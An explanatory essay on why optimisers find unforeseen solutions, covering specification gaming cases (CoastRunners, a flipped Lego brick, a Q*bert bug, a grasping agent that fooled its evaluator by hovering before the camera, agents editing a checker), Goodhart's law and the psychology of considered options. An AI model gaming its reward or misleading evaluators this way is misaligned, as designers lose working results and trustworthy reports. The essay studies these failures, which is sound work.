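# Why optimisers find solutions that people would not consider, and how often those solutions are better

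## What an optimiser is given and what its user wants

An optimiser is any process that generates candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the ones with the highest score. Researchers use optimisers to design hardware, write software, play games and train AI systems. A person, here called the designer, defines the score as something a computer can measure. What the designer wants is often hard to measure, so the score is a stand-in for it. Sometimes the top-scoring solution is one nobody had thought of. Some of these solutions are real advances, but others score well without doing what the designer wanted, which AI researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

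The usual example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people who play it think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect the racing and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after being knocked over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally.

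On average, the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of players or runs behind the average. The agent's training rewarded only points, whereas the people were presumably mostly trying to win the race, since OpenAI expects the vast majority of humans to try to finish. The comparison is therefore good evidence that circling scores more points than racing, but not that the agent handled the boat better than a person who had also decided to stay in the lagoon.

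In this case the game's score is the proxy, the measurable objective that the optimiser is given. The intended goal is to finish the race fast. The designers are the OpenAI researchers, who used the game's own score instead of writing one. The optimiser is the training algorithm, and its search space is the set of all candidates it could return. Here, that means every way of steering the boat that the agent can learn, including circling in the lagoon as well as racing properly.

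An exploit is a solution that scores well on the proxy without serving the intended goal. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), defines the behaviour in nearly the same way, as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An unexpected improvement is a solution that the designer did not foresee and that serves the intended goal better than the known ones. Both can look strange, so strangeness alone doesn't show which of the two a solution is.

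Krakovna and colleagues trace the circling to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps along the way as well as for the final result. Shaping helps because an agent rewarded only at the finish has very little to learn from at the start. But it can change which behaviour gets the most reward, unless the added rewards are "potential-based", meaning that they depend only on the change in some fixed measure of position, such as the distance left to the finish line. A boat that circles then loses on one half of the lap whatever it gained on the other. The CoastRunners targets gave a new reward each time they reappeared, so a boat could keep collecting rewards by circling for as long as the game lasted.

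### How the search works

Evolutionary search imitates breeding. A program scores each candidate in a starting population with a formula called a fitness function, copies the best, changes the copies at random, and repeats this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. The fitness function might measure how far the robot walks before it falls, and the program then breeds from the controllers that made it walk farthest.

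Reinforcement learning produced the boat's behaviour. In this method, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment, which returns a number called the reward. The algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's behaviour is close to random at first, but after enough rounds it consists mostly of actions that have brought reward.

Picking the best of n samples is simpler still. A generator, often a language model, produces n candidates, a scoring function rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Neither the generator nor the scoring function changes during the process. With n = 1, the user gets an ordinary draw from the base distribution, which is how often the generator proposes each candidate before any selection by score. With n = 10,000, the user gets something from roughly the top ten-thousandth of what the generator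 produces, as ranked by the scoring function. Increasing n therefore increases the selection pressure, which is the degree to which the score, rather than the base distribution, determines the result.

With all of these methods, the intended goal can affect the outcome only through what the search proposes and how it scores the proposals. OpenAI suggested remedies of both kinds for the boat. Training an agent to imitate people would change the proposals, since nearly everyone who plays tries to finish the race. Having people rate whole episodes would change the scores, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. They also suggested inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that this could also go wrong. An agent that had learned from racing games that penalise leaving the road only slightly might wrongly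 treat it as minor where it's serious.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered a related problem in monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a stable statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. His remark became known as Goodhart's law. In a bibliography of its conference volumes, the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper for a Sydney conference that July as the first to mention it.

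*Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned blog post written in the first person, appears to reproduce an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart himself. It says that in the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by steering some measure of the money supply. Each country chose the measure that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The post describes the law as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Goodhart similarly remarks in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles.

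Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, later extended Goodhart's law to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This slogan doesn't explain why the measure gets worse or how much worse it gets.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its basic set-up, every possible state s of the world has a measured value M(s) and a true value G(s), which the person choosing doesn't fully know. The person accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, and optimises harder by raising c.

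Regressional failure comes from noise. If M = G + noise, a state with a very high M probably has both a high G and lucky noise, so its G will on average fall short of M. If G and the noise are independent and both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a state that measures 10 has an average G of 5. Similarly, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will pass over some shorter players who are better. With normal distributions the damage is mild, because selecting for a higher M still raises G, though by less than the measurements suggest. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, in the same simple model, the damage depends heavily on how common very large noise values are. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than G's, G tends to fall as M rises among the top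 values of M.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches states unlike the ones in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Height helps in basketball over the normal range of heights, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), needed leg braces to walk. The model behind the proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or conditions may be different at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low above the speeds they can tolerate, so their readings no longer track wind damage in the same way. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp.

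In causal failure, somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise the grades in the register without teaching anybody anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example involving reward models, which are networks that learn to predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting answers by score will produce longer answers that are no better.

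Adversarial failure requires a second party with different aims. The usual example is a story, perhaps untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Adversarial failure is probably the form closest to Goodhart's own case, because the people and firms a central bank regulates have reason to change their behaviour once it sets a target.

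The boat doesn't fit neatly under any one of these. Noise had nothing to do with it. Extremal failure seems the nearest match, because points and progress probably do go together among people who are trying to race, and the agent's play was well outside that range. But Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version of the cobra effect in which an agent with an incentive to raise a metric finds and changes some cause of it that had stayed constant in the situation the designer considered. Time spent beside reappearing targets looks like such a cause. Which description is better depends partly on whether a trained agent counts as a party with aims of its own, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together.

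### Why a program can surprise its author

An algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions in a fixed order, but for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. Lehman and colleagues cite this well-known result from theoretical computer science. Optimisers are also hard to predict for a simpler reason. The designer knows the scoring rule and can score any candidate she is shown, but she doesn't know which candidate will score highest. If she could tell that from the rule, she wouldn't need a search. The scoring rule in CoastRunners was no secret, and anyone who had thought of the lagoon could have estimated by hand what a lap was worth.

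Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from the experimenter's expectations, and they warn that hindsight makes such outcomes look more predictable than they were. The definition seems fair, but it makes surprise depend partly on the person. A designer who had spent a week playing CoastRunners for points might well have expected the circling.

### The argument in four premises

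The unpredictability of a search doesn't explain why its surprises should be unwelcome. A process that nobody can foresee might just as well turn up improvements. To reach the pessimistic conclusion one needs something like the following:

1. A designer checks a proxy against the solutions that come to mind.
2. The optimiser searches beyond those solutions, and something out there scores higher.
3. Most of what scores well out there does not serve the intended goal.
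4. The search is strong enough to reach it.

If all of this holds, the optimiser tends to return something that the designer neither foresaw nor wants.

CoastRunners fits the first premise well, because the researchers judged the score with racing in mind. Krakovna and colleagues think this is typical. They say the false assumptions in a task specification are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer", and that such gaps become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. The second premise can fail. In noughts and crosses, a patient designer can list every possible game, so an optimiser can't find one outside the list.

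Krakovna and colleagues suggest that even when an objective is only slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one. A poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not measure it. If they are right, weak search has limited the effects of designers' mistakes, and this protection will disappear as algorithms improve.

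The argument depends heavily on premise 3, the claim that most high-scoring solutions miss the goal, and the boat example supports this premise least. The lagoon shows that an exploit existed, but not what share of the unforeseen, high-scoring ways to play CoastRunners were exploits. If exploits make up a small share of such solutions for some task, the same blind spots and powerful search will mostly produce unexpected improvements.

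"Most" is also ambiguous. An optimiser's base distribution makes it far more likely to propose some high-scoring solutions than others, so solutions should be weighted by how often the search would propose them rather than counted equally. A language model trained on human writing proposes familiar kinds of solution much more often than random mutation does. The premise could therefore be true of an evolutionary search and false of a language model, even on the same task with the same scoring rule.

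## What makes a solution a cheat rather than a good surprise

To say what share of unforeseen, high-scoring solutions are exploits, we need a way to recognise an exploit. The definition doesn't specify who decides what serves the intended goal, or on what evidence. Four simpler tests each give wrong answers in some cases, though they seem to avoid this problem. One could call a solution an exploit if it surprises the designer, if it breaks a written rule, if the designer would rewrite the proxy on seeing it, or if it raises the proxy while lowering the "true reward", a number for how well the solution serves the goal. Three well-known cases help to show where these tests fail.

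### Three hard cases

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their shaped reward gave 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for getting it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for finishing the stack. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But one version, tried while they were still designing the reward, measured height from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it used the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down, so the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

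The second case comes from a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, which ended in 1997 with a contest in five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. Most students submitted conventional search programs, but one entry, described by Lehman and colleagues, was a neural network bred by evolutionary search. Its output format let it choose squares very far away, and networks that did so on their first move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

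In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tried a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s on Q\*bert and seven other games. One training run produced a program that completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The second level never started, but the cubes blinked and the program kept gaining points until time ran out, finishing with close to a million. The previous best score was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues, who add that the original game's developers hadn't known about the bug.

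### Surprise and broken rules

All three results surprised people, but improvements do that too. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolutionary search that Babak Hodjat set up to find rules for selectively forwarding an input signal. The search returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected that these solutions exploited a bug in the scoring, so they tested one on every possible case. It got every case right. It needed fewer rules because it made use of the order in which the software evaluated them.

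A solution can also stop being surprising and still fail at the task. After Popov's team had seen the arm flip the brick once, a second flip would not have surprised them, but the bricks would still have been unstacked.

Checking whether a solution broke a rule is easier than checking what somebody expected, but it's hard to find a broken rule in these cases. The arm's reward didn't forbid flipping a brick, and the Q\*bert program only moved the joystick. Lehman and colleagues call the distant noughts-and-crosses moves "non-existent", yet every square exists on an infinite board. Written rules often don't cover such cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of reward hacking by AI agents, suggests this is because a task description in ordinary language tells the agent what to do without listing every action it may or may not take.

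Even when everyone can watch the behaviour, it may be unclear whether it breaks a rule. The Freiburg team's method found another Q\*bert trick, in which the player jumps off the pyramid with an enemy close behind. The enemy follows and dies, and the program repeats this indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points to gain a new one, which would make the trick a legitimate, if odd, tactic. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, say that a bug stops the game from counting the lost life. Either way, the trick doesn't help someone who wants a program that plays through the levels.

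A solution can also look like a loophole and still be good. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which researchers wanted a wide range of gaits, so that it could keep walking with broken legs or motors. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time. In simulation, the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Nobody had this gait in mind, but it seems useful for a robot that may lose the use of its feet.

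### Whether the designer would rewrite the proxy

A better test is whether the designer would rewrite the proxy, because her answer depends on what she wanted. By this test the Lego flip is correctly counted as a cheat, since Popov and colleagues treated it as a failure of reward design. The policy they eventually reported stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 simulated trials.

The test covers the other cases only if "rewriting the proxy" includes repairs to the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as bugs. The remedy for a flawed reward is usually to change what earns points, and the remedy for a gap is to fix the bug or write down a constraint that everyone had taken for granted. In Q\*bert, the scoring rules are reasonable enough, and the fault is in the game's code. The paper describes the boundary between the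 two kinds of flaw as fuzzy, because the rewards and the environment define the task together.

Even so, the Freiburg team rewrote nothing. They list the bug among their paper's contributions, as a way to "unprecedented high scores", and their results table includes the points gained from it. By this test the Q\*bert program is not an exploit, although it stopped playing the game after one level. The test can also wrongly classify a real improvement as an exploit, since a designer might rewrite a proxy afterwards just to set a harder target.

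### Lowering the true reward

If somebody could write down the true reward, we could define an exploit as a solution that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but whether a solution qualified would depend on the baseline. An arm that flips a brick stacks none, but neither does an untrained arm, so flipping lowers the true reward only in comparison with an arm that can stack.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid choosing a starting point by comparing every pair of candidates. Their definition classifies proxies rather than solutions. The candidates are policies, meaning rules for choosing an action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′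 such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if the set of policies being considered contains a pair, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged doesn't make the proxy hackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A policy of cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. The proxy ranks the two policies the wrong way round, so it is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safe if the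 robot must either clean a room or leave it, with nothing in between, because no set of rooms then scores higher on the proxy than a set that is worth more to the owner.

That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, while another cleans the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the first policy a score of 1 and the second 0.9, but their values to the owner are 1 and 1.9.

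Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies leaves room to adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two sets of weights rank the policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, some small change in those frequencies will increase one sum and decrease the other.

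The set of all policies, random ones included, leaves this kind of room. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. The result changes for a finite set, such as all the policies that involve no randomness in an environment with finitely many states and actions. If such a set contains policies that really behave differently, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, though the designer may not have written that proxy. The proofs assume that the environment is finite and that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

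Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a pair of policies against the proxy even if no search would ever move from one to the other. A dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable just because some policy solves climate change and leaves the plates dirty, though they note that nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work should weight policies by how likely the search is to encounter them. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The theorem therefore rules out an imperfect proxy that is safe under any search, but it doesn't distinguish a cheat like the brick-flipping arm from a good surprise like the elbow-walking robot.

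Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They choose a reference policy and require that the proxy correlates with the true reward for that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation requirement excludes measures that have nothing to do with what someone cares about, since a bad result from optimising one hardly counts as reward hacking, a difficulty raised in a FAR.AI talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. This definition settles what "lower" means, but somebody has to choose the reference policy. The brick-flipping arm is worse than a controller that can already stack, but no worse than an untrained arm.

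### The designer's informed verdict

Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives on specification gaming. For people who develop learning algorithms, a task tests whether the algorithm can achieve a given objective. They don't mind if it uses a loophole, and a novel one is even a good sign. For people who want the bricks stacked, the same behaviour is a failure, but the fault lies in the description of the task rather than in the algorithm. The Freiburg team took the first view of their Q\*bert result and called it "particularly interesting", whereas MIT Technology Review's 2018 headline was *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating*.

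Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. The flipped brick is at one end, and Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts, is at the other. They admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

Any sensible test of whether a solution is a cheat has to refer to the goal, because the same act can serve one goal and defeat another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes one prompt that asks the model to exploit the scoring whenever it can, because this will show the developers where their training tasks are vulnerable. Another prompt tells the model that such behaviour is undesirable and that it should solve problems normally. Rigging a test is a cheat only under the second prompt, because the first asks for it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly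 treats reward hacking as a property of the model, its training reward and the true reward taken together.

Once the goal is fixed, the designer can usually tell which kind of solution she has. Krakovna and colleagues observe that judging whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than specifying it in advance. For example, anyone can see that an upside-down brick on the table is not stacked on the other one. Byrnes, in *steve2152's Shortform*, uses this judgement to define reward hacking as getting a high reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. Other observers will often agree with the designer, apparently including the systems themselves. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reports that language models disavow cheating strategies when asked about them.

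But the designer needs to know how the solution got its score. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent meant to grasp an object instead learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person evaluating it. A second camera angle would presumably have shown that the agent wasn't holding the object. Hodjat's team could have made the opposite mistake by throwing out the compact solution without testing it.

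An exploit is a solution that scores well on the proxy but that the designer, knowing how it got the score, would judge not to serve her goal. The high score is essential. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced Krakovna's list of cases, describes the category as somewhat vague but restricts it to clear hacks, excluding solutions that are merely poor. When the Freiburg team's program played the Atari game Seaquest, it dived to the sea bed, fired left and right, and soon died for lack of oxygen, which was bad play rather than an exploit.

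Some cases will remain unsettled because the designer never decided what she wanted. The memory trick in the Texas contest was an exploit if the contest was about playing five-in-a-row well, but a fair win if it was about writing programs that survive whatever an opponent sends them. Other cases are ambiguous even to a careful observer. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks for AI agents, used language models to read every trial, then checked each counted exploit by hand against the agent's commands, its instructions and the grader. The audit recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately and left eleven borderline cases uncounted, including some in which an agent ran development measurements through an edited copy of a checker. Such cases make any count of exploits somewhat uncertain, but exploits are still worth counting.

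### Three yardsticks for "outperforms"

A machine's solution can outperform a human one by scoring higher on the proxy, by serving the intended goal better in the designer's informed judgement, or by working better once built or deployed. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners beat human players only on proxy score.

Proxy scores are the easiest to obtain, but even they can be ambiguous. The Q\*bert program's million points came from its best games. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran it 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, the average score was 263,242, about eleven times the old record. But the standard deviation was 433,050, and 22 of the games ended with a low score, far below the average.

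The designer's judgement of a solution can also differ from how well it performs in use. Popov and colleagues would presumably count a stacked brick as a success, but their 95.5 percent figure is for a simulated arm. They say that early experiments on a physical arm generally agreed with the simulation, and they're optimistic that the numbers will hold. The five-in-a-row network is more fragile, since its opening move would gain nothing against an opponent that didn't need to store the whole board. The Q\*bert bug may not even occur on a different machine. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told BBC News, in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". He didn't know the code of the version the researchers had used, but he doubted that the arcade game would behave the same way.

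## Which options people consider when they plan

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that a designer checks a proxy against the solutions that come to mind. Psychologists call these the consideration set, meaning the few options a person thinks of before deliberately comparing them. Morris, Phillips and colleagues found in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that people typically report considering two to four options before a decision.

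Experiments suggest that the few options people think of first are far from a random sample of everything possible, and that they are especially unlikely to include an exploit, which a random sample would sometimes contain.

### Common and good

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) invented a hobby called "flubbing" so that nobody would have experience of it. They showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 others had flubbed in the past week, along with a health grade for each amount. Half the participants read that more flubbing was healthier, and the other half read that anything beyond a few minutes was risky. The researchers then asked participants, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind.

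That number averaged 60 when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was unhealthy. When the researchers asked participants for the average amount they had seen, the answers were much closer, at 49 and 41. The health grades therefore affected what came to mind much more than beliefs about what was usual. In a follow-up with 101 people, some participants saw irrelevant altitude labels instead of health labels, and these had less influence on the number that came to mind.

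Bear and colleagues compared several formulas for the chance that an amount x comes to mind. The best was

Stat(x) × Ideal(x) + C,

where Stat(x) is how common the amount is, Ideal(x) is how good it is, and C is a small constant that gives every amount some chance. A formula that added the first two terms fitted worse, although it had two more adjustable parameters. With addition, a very common amount would come to mind however bad it was. With multiplication, a low value for either term is enough to make an amount unlikely to come to mind.

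Suppose the same formula applies to engineering solutions, although that is a large step from minutes of flubbing. If we ignore C, a solution that is a tenth as common as the usual one and a tenth as good would be a hundredth as likely to come to mind. Most exploits are both uncommon and, from the designer's point of view, bad. An unexpected improvement is also uncommon, but it's good, so the designer is more likely to think of it than of an exploit. This advantage disappears if the improvement looks bad at first, as a six-legged robot walking on its elbows might.

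A second experiment used 40 everyday quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. One group of people estimated either the average or the ideal, and another gave the first number that came to mind. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the mean of the second group's answers lay between the estimated average and the estimated ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and similarly concluded that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

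### Proposing and choosing

An action that is generally valuable can still be wrong for the task at hand. Morris and colleagues distinguish two estimates of an action's value. Cached value is remembered from past experience and takes almost no effort to recall, as when someone who has often enjoyed steak remembers it as good. Context-specific value takes more thought, as when that person realises that steak is a bad choice tonight because the guest is vegetarian. The researchers propose that people use cached value to come up with a few options and then work out context-specific value only for those.

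In one of the nine experiments, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the restrictions.

The analysis covered 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 percent were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and only 13 percent were below it. For suitability under the dental restrictions, the figures were 49 percent and 33 percent. But of the foods people chose, 85 percent were above the midpoint for suitability and 3 percent were below it. People chose sensibly from the foods they thought of, but general liking influenced which foods came to mind more than the restrictions did.

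This experiment can't show which foods people failed to think of, and they may just know more foods that they like. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a fixed set of options, the months of the year. Participants first learned an arbitrary number of points for each month by choosing between pairs of months for money. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers stressed that the points no longer mattered, but high-scoring months still came to mind more often. The effect was modest. It appeared in all three versions of the experiment, each with more than 300 people, but was only just statistically significant in two of them. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

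These two lines of research give different results on how much frequency matters. In the experiment on everyday quantities, the average predicted people's first numbers much better than the ideal did. But when Morris and colleagues asked 105 people how often they ate each food, general liking predicted what came to mind nearly three times as strongly as frequency did. How much frequency matters probably depends on the task, since naming a number of hours doesn't involve choosing between things one might want.

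People also find it hard to reverse the habit. Morris and colleagues asked some participants which dinner they would most want somebody to cook for them, and others which they would least want. People looking for a disliked meal were more than six times as likely to think of a liked one as people looking for a liked meal were to think of a disliked one. A designer who asks how her proxy could go wrong has a similar task, because she is looking for solutions she would normally avoid.

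People have good reason to consider only a few options, because examining each one takes time they could spend acting. In a simulation by Morris and colleagues, an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Examining an action takes 1 unit and performing one takes 25. An agent that examines everything can act only once, while one that relies on memory alone can act 41 times. Examining all 1,000 actions was never the best strategy. When remembered values were an imperfect guide to present ones, the best strategy was to examine between 2 and 12 of the actions with the highest remembered values.

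The simulation represents a person who makes many ordinary decisions, such as what to have for dinner. Morris and colleagues say it doesn't cover once-in-a-lifetime decisions, where more thought would be worthwhile. Setting the objective for a powerful search may be closer to a once-in-a-lifetime decision, because the designer writes the proxy once and the optimiser may then test millions of candidates against it.

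### Experts and familiar solutions

Experience gives experts better options to remember, but it can also keep them from seeing a better solution, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, showed strong chess players a position that contained a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who had found the familiar checkmate said they were looking for a faster one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found.

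*Inflexibility of Experts*, a companion paper by the same researchers that year, found that a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were less prone to this effect, so expertise also offers some protection.

Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, gave some engineers an example solution before they started designing and gave others none. Those who had seen the example tended to reproduce its features, including its flaws.

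People also tend to overlook solutions that take something away. Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021), in *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes*, asked participants to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single brick at one corner. Each brick they added cost ten cents of their payment. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner brick, so that the roof sat directly on the structure below. 41 percent of participants did so, compared with 61 percent when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free.

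All three findings suggest that a designer who has a familiar solution in mind when she writes a proxy will probably check the proxy against that solution and close variants of it.

### The stuck jar and the dynamite

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, suspected a similar blind spot in people who propose goals for very capable AI systems. His essay *Missing the weird alternative* considers a proposal to have an AI produce smiles. Its supporters imagine the AI making people happy. They don't consider that regular doses of heroin would produce more smiles, or that turning all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces would produce more still.

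One explanation in the essay is that people search only for plans they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite, because blowing up the jar ranks so low in her preferences that searching for such plans would waste effort. Similarly, someone who wants people to be happy doesn't think of making them smile without being happy.

Yudkowsky objects that this argument seems to prove too much. A chess player looks for her opponent's best moves, which are the ones she would least like to see. If people could search only among plans they like, she couldn't do this. He suggests two replies. Taking another's perspective may require a separate, deliberate step, and someone who feels warmly towards an AI may not take it. People may also be good only at imagining familiar motives, such as an opponent's wish to win or an enemy's hatred, and not a desire for tiny smiley faces,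 which their ancestors never encountered in anyone.

The essay openly speculates about psychology and reports no experiments, but one of Morris and colleagues' dinner experiments bears on the first reply. They asked people to cook for a friend on crutches who was allergic to seeds and disliked moist or chewy food, and told them that they wouldn't eat any of the food themselves. Among the 90 participants analysed, how much they generally liked a food still predicted more than three times as strongly as its suitability for the friend whether it came to mind. The participants then chose among the foods they had thought of mainly by suitability.

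People can apparently judge options from someone else's point of view while still drawing most of those options from their own habits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one's own taste is a reasonable first guess at a friend's. But this tendency would explain why chess is an easy case. A player probably thinks of good moves for her opponent without much effort because she has often seen similar moves succeed, whereas nobody has that sort of experience with making microscopic smiley faces.

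The essay also suggests that people don't look for "weird" plans unless they make an explicit effort. A plan is weird in this sense if it violates a generalisation people rely on without noticing, such as that tiny molecular objects don't solve most problems. This fits the finding that uncommon options rarely come to mind.

Alternatively, the supporters may have noticed that making people happy increases smiles and never searched for something that would increase them more. Yudkowsky thinks some people imagine the AI producing smiles as a kind of hobby, when in fact it would choose every action by how many smiles it expected to result. Failing to search should be easier to correct than a biased search, since pointing out the alternative ought to be enough.

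Yudkowsky says that people resist when someone points it out. He compares them to an employee who wants a raise and argues that the raise would make the project more efficient. In his view, once people have settled on a plan they like, they look for reasons why it's also the best way to achieve the AI's goal, and they argue against any rival plan. He might be right, but his only evidence is his own impression of such arguments. Some of those people may simply have doubted that an AI would ever pursue smiles so literally.

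### Two meanings of "would not consider"

When we say that a person "would not consider" a solution, we may mean that it never came to mind, as with the dynamite. We may also mean that it came to mind but a norm ruled it out, as when an athlete knows about a banned drug and refuses to take it.

A designer can't write a rule against an exploit she never thought of. If she thought of it but dismissed it as cheating, she could have written the rule, and may have left it out because she assumed nobody would do such a thing. The difference also matters when we compare an optimiser with a human planner who works on the same task and shares the intended goal. A planner who doesn't propose the exploit may have thought of it and rejected it.

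People's final choices don't show whether they rejected an option or never thought of it. Morris and colleagues came closer to finding out by asking people for every option that had come to mind, even those they had rejected immediately. Another method is to remind people of an option and see whether they take it. In the Lego experiment, a reminder raised the share who removed a brick by 20 percentage points. This suggests that many of the people who weren't reminded hadn't thought of removing one, though some may have thought of it and been unsure whether it would cost them money.

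Norms can very quickly affect which actions people judge to be possible. In a blog post about experiments published in 2017, Phillips describes Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether various actions were possible for him, including hailing a taxi, teleporting and sneaking onto public transport. The experiments used 144 such events. Half of the participants had to answer within a second and a half, while the others had time to think. Those who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral actions impossible and, to a lesser extent, irrational ones.

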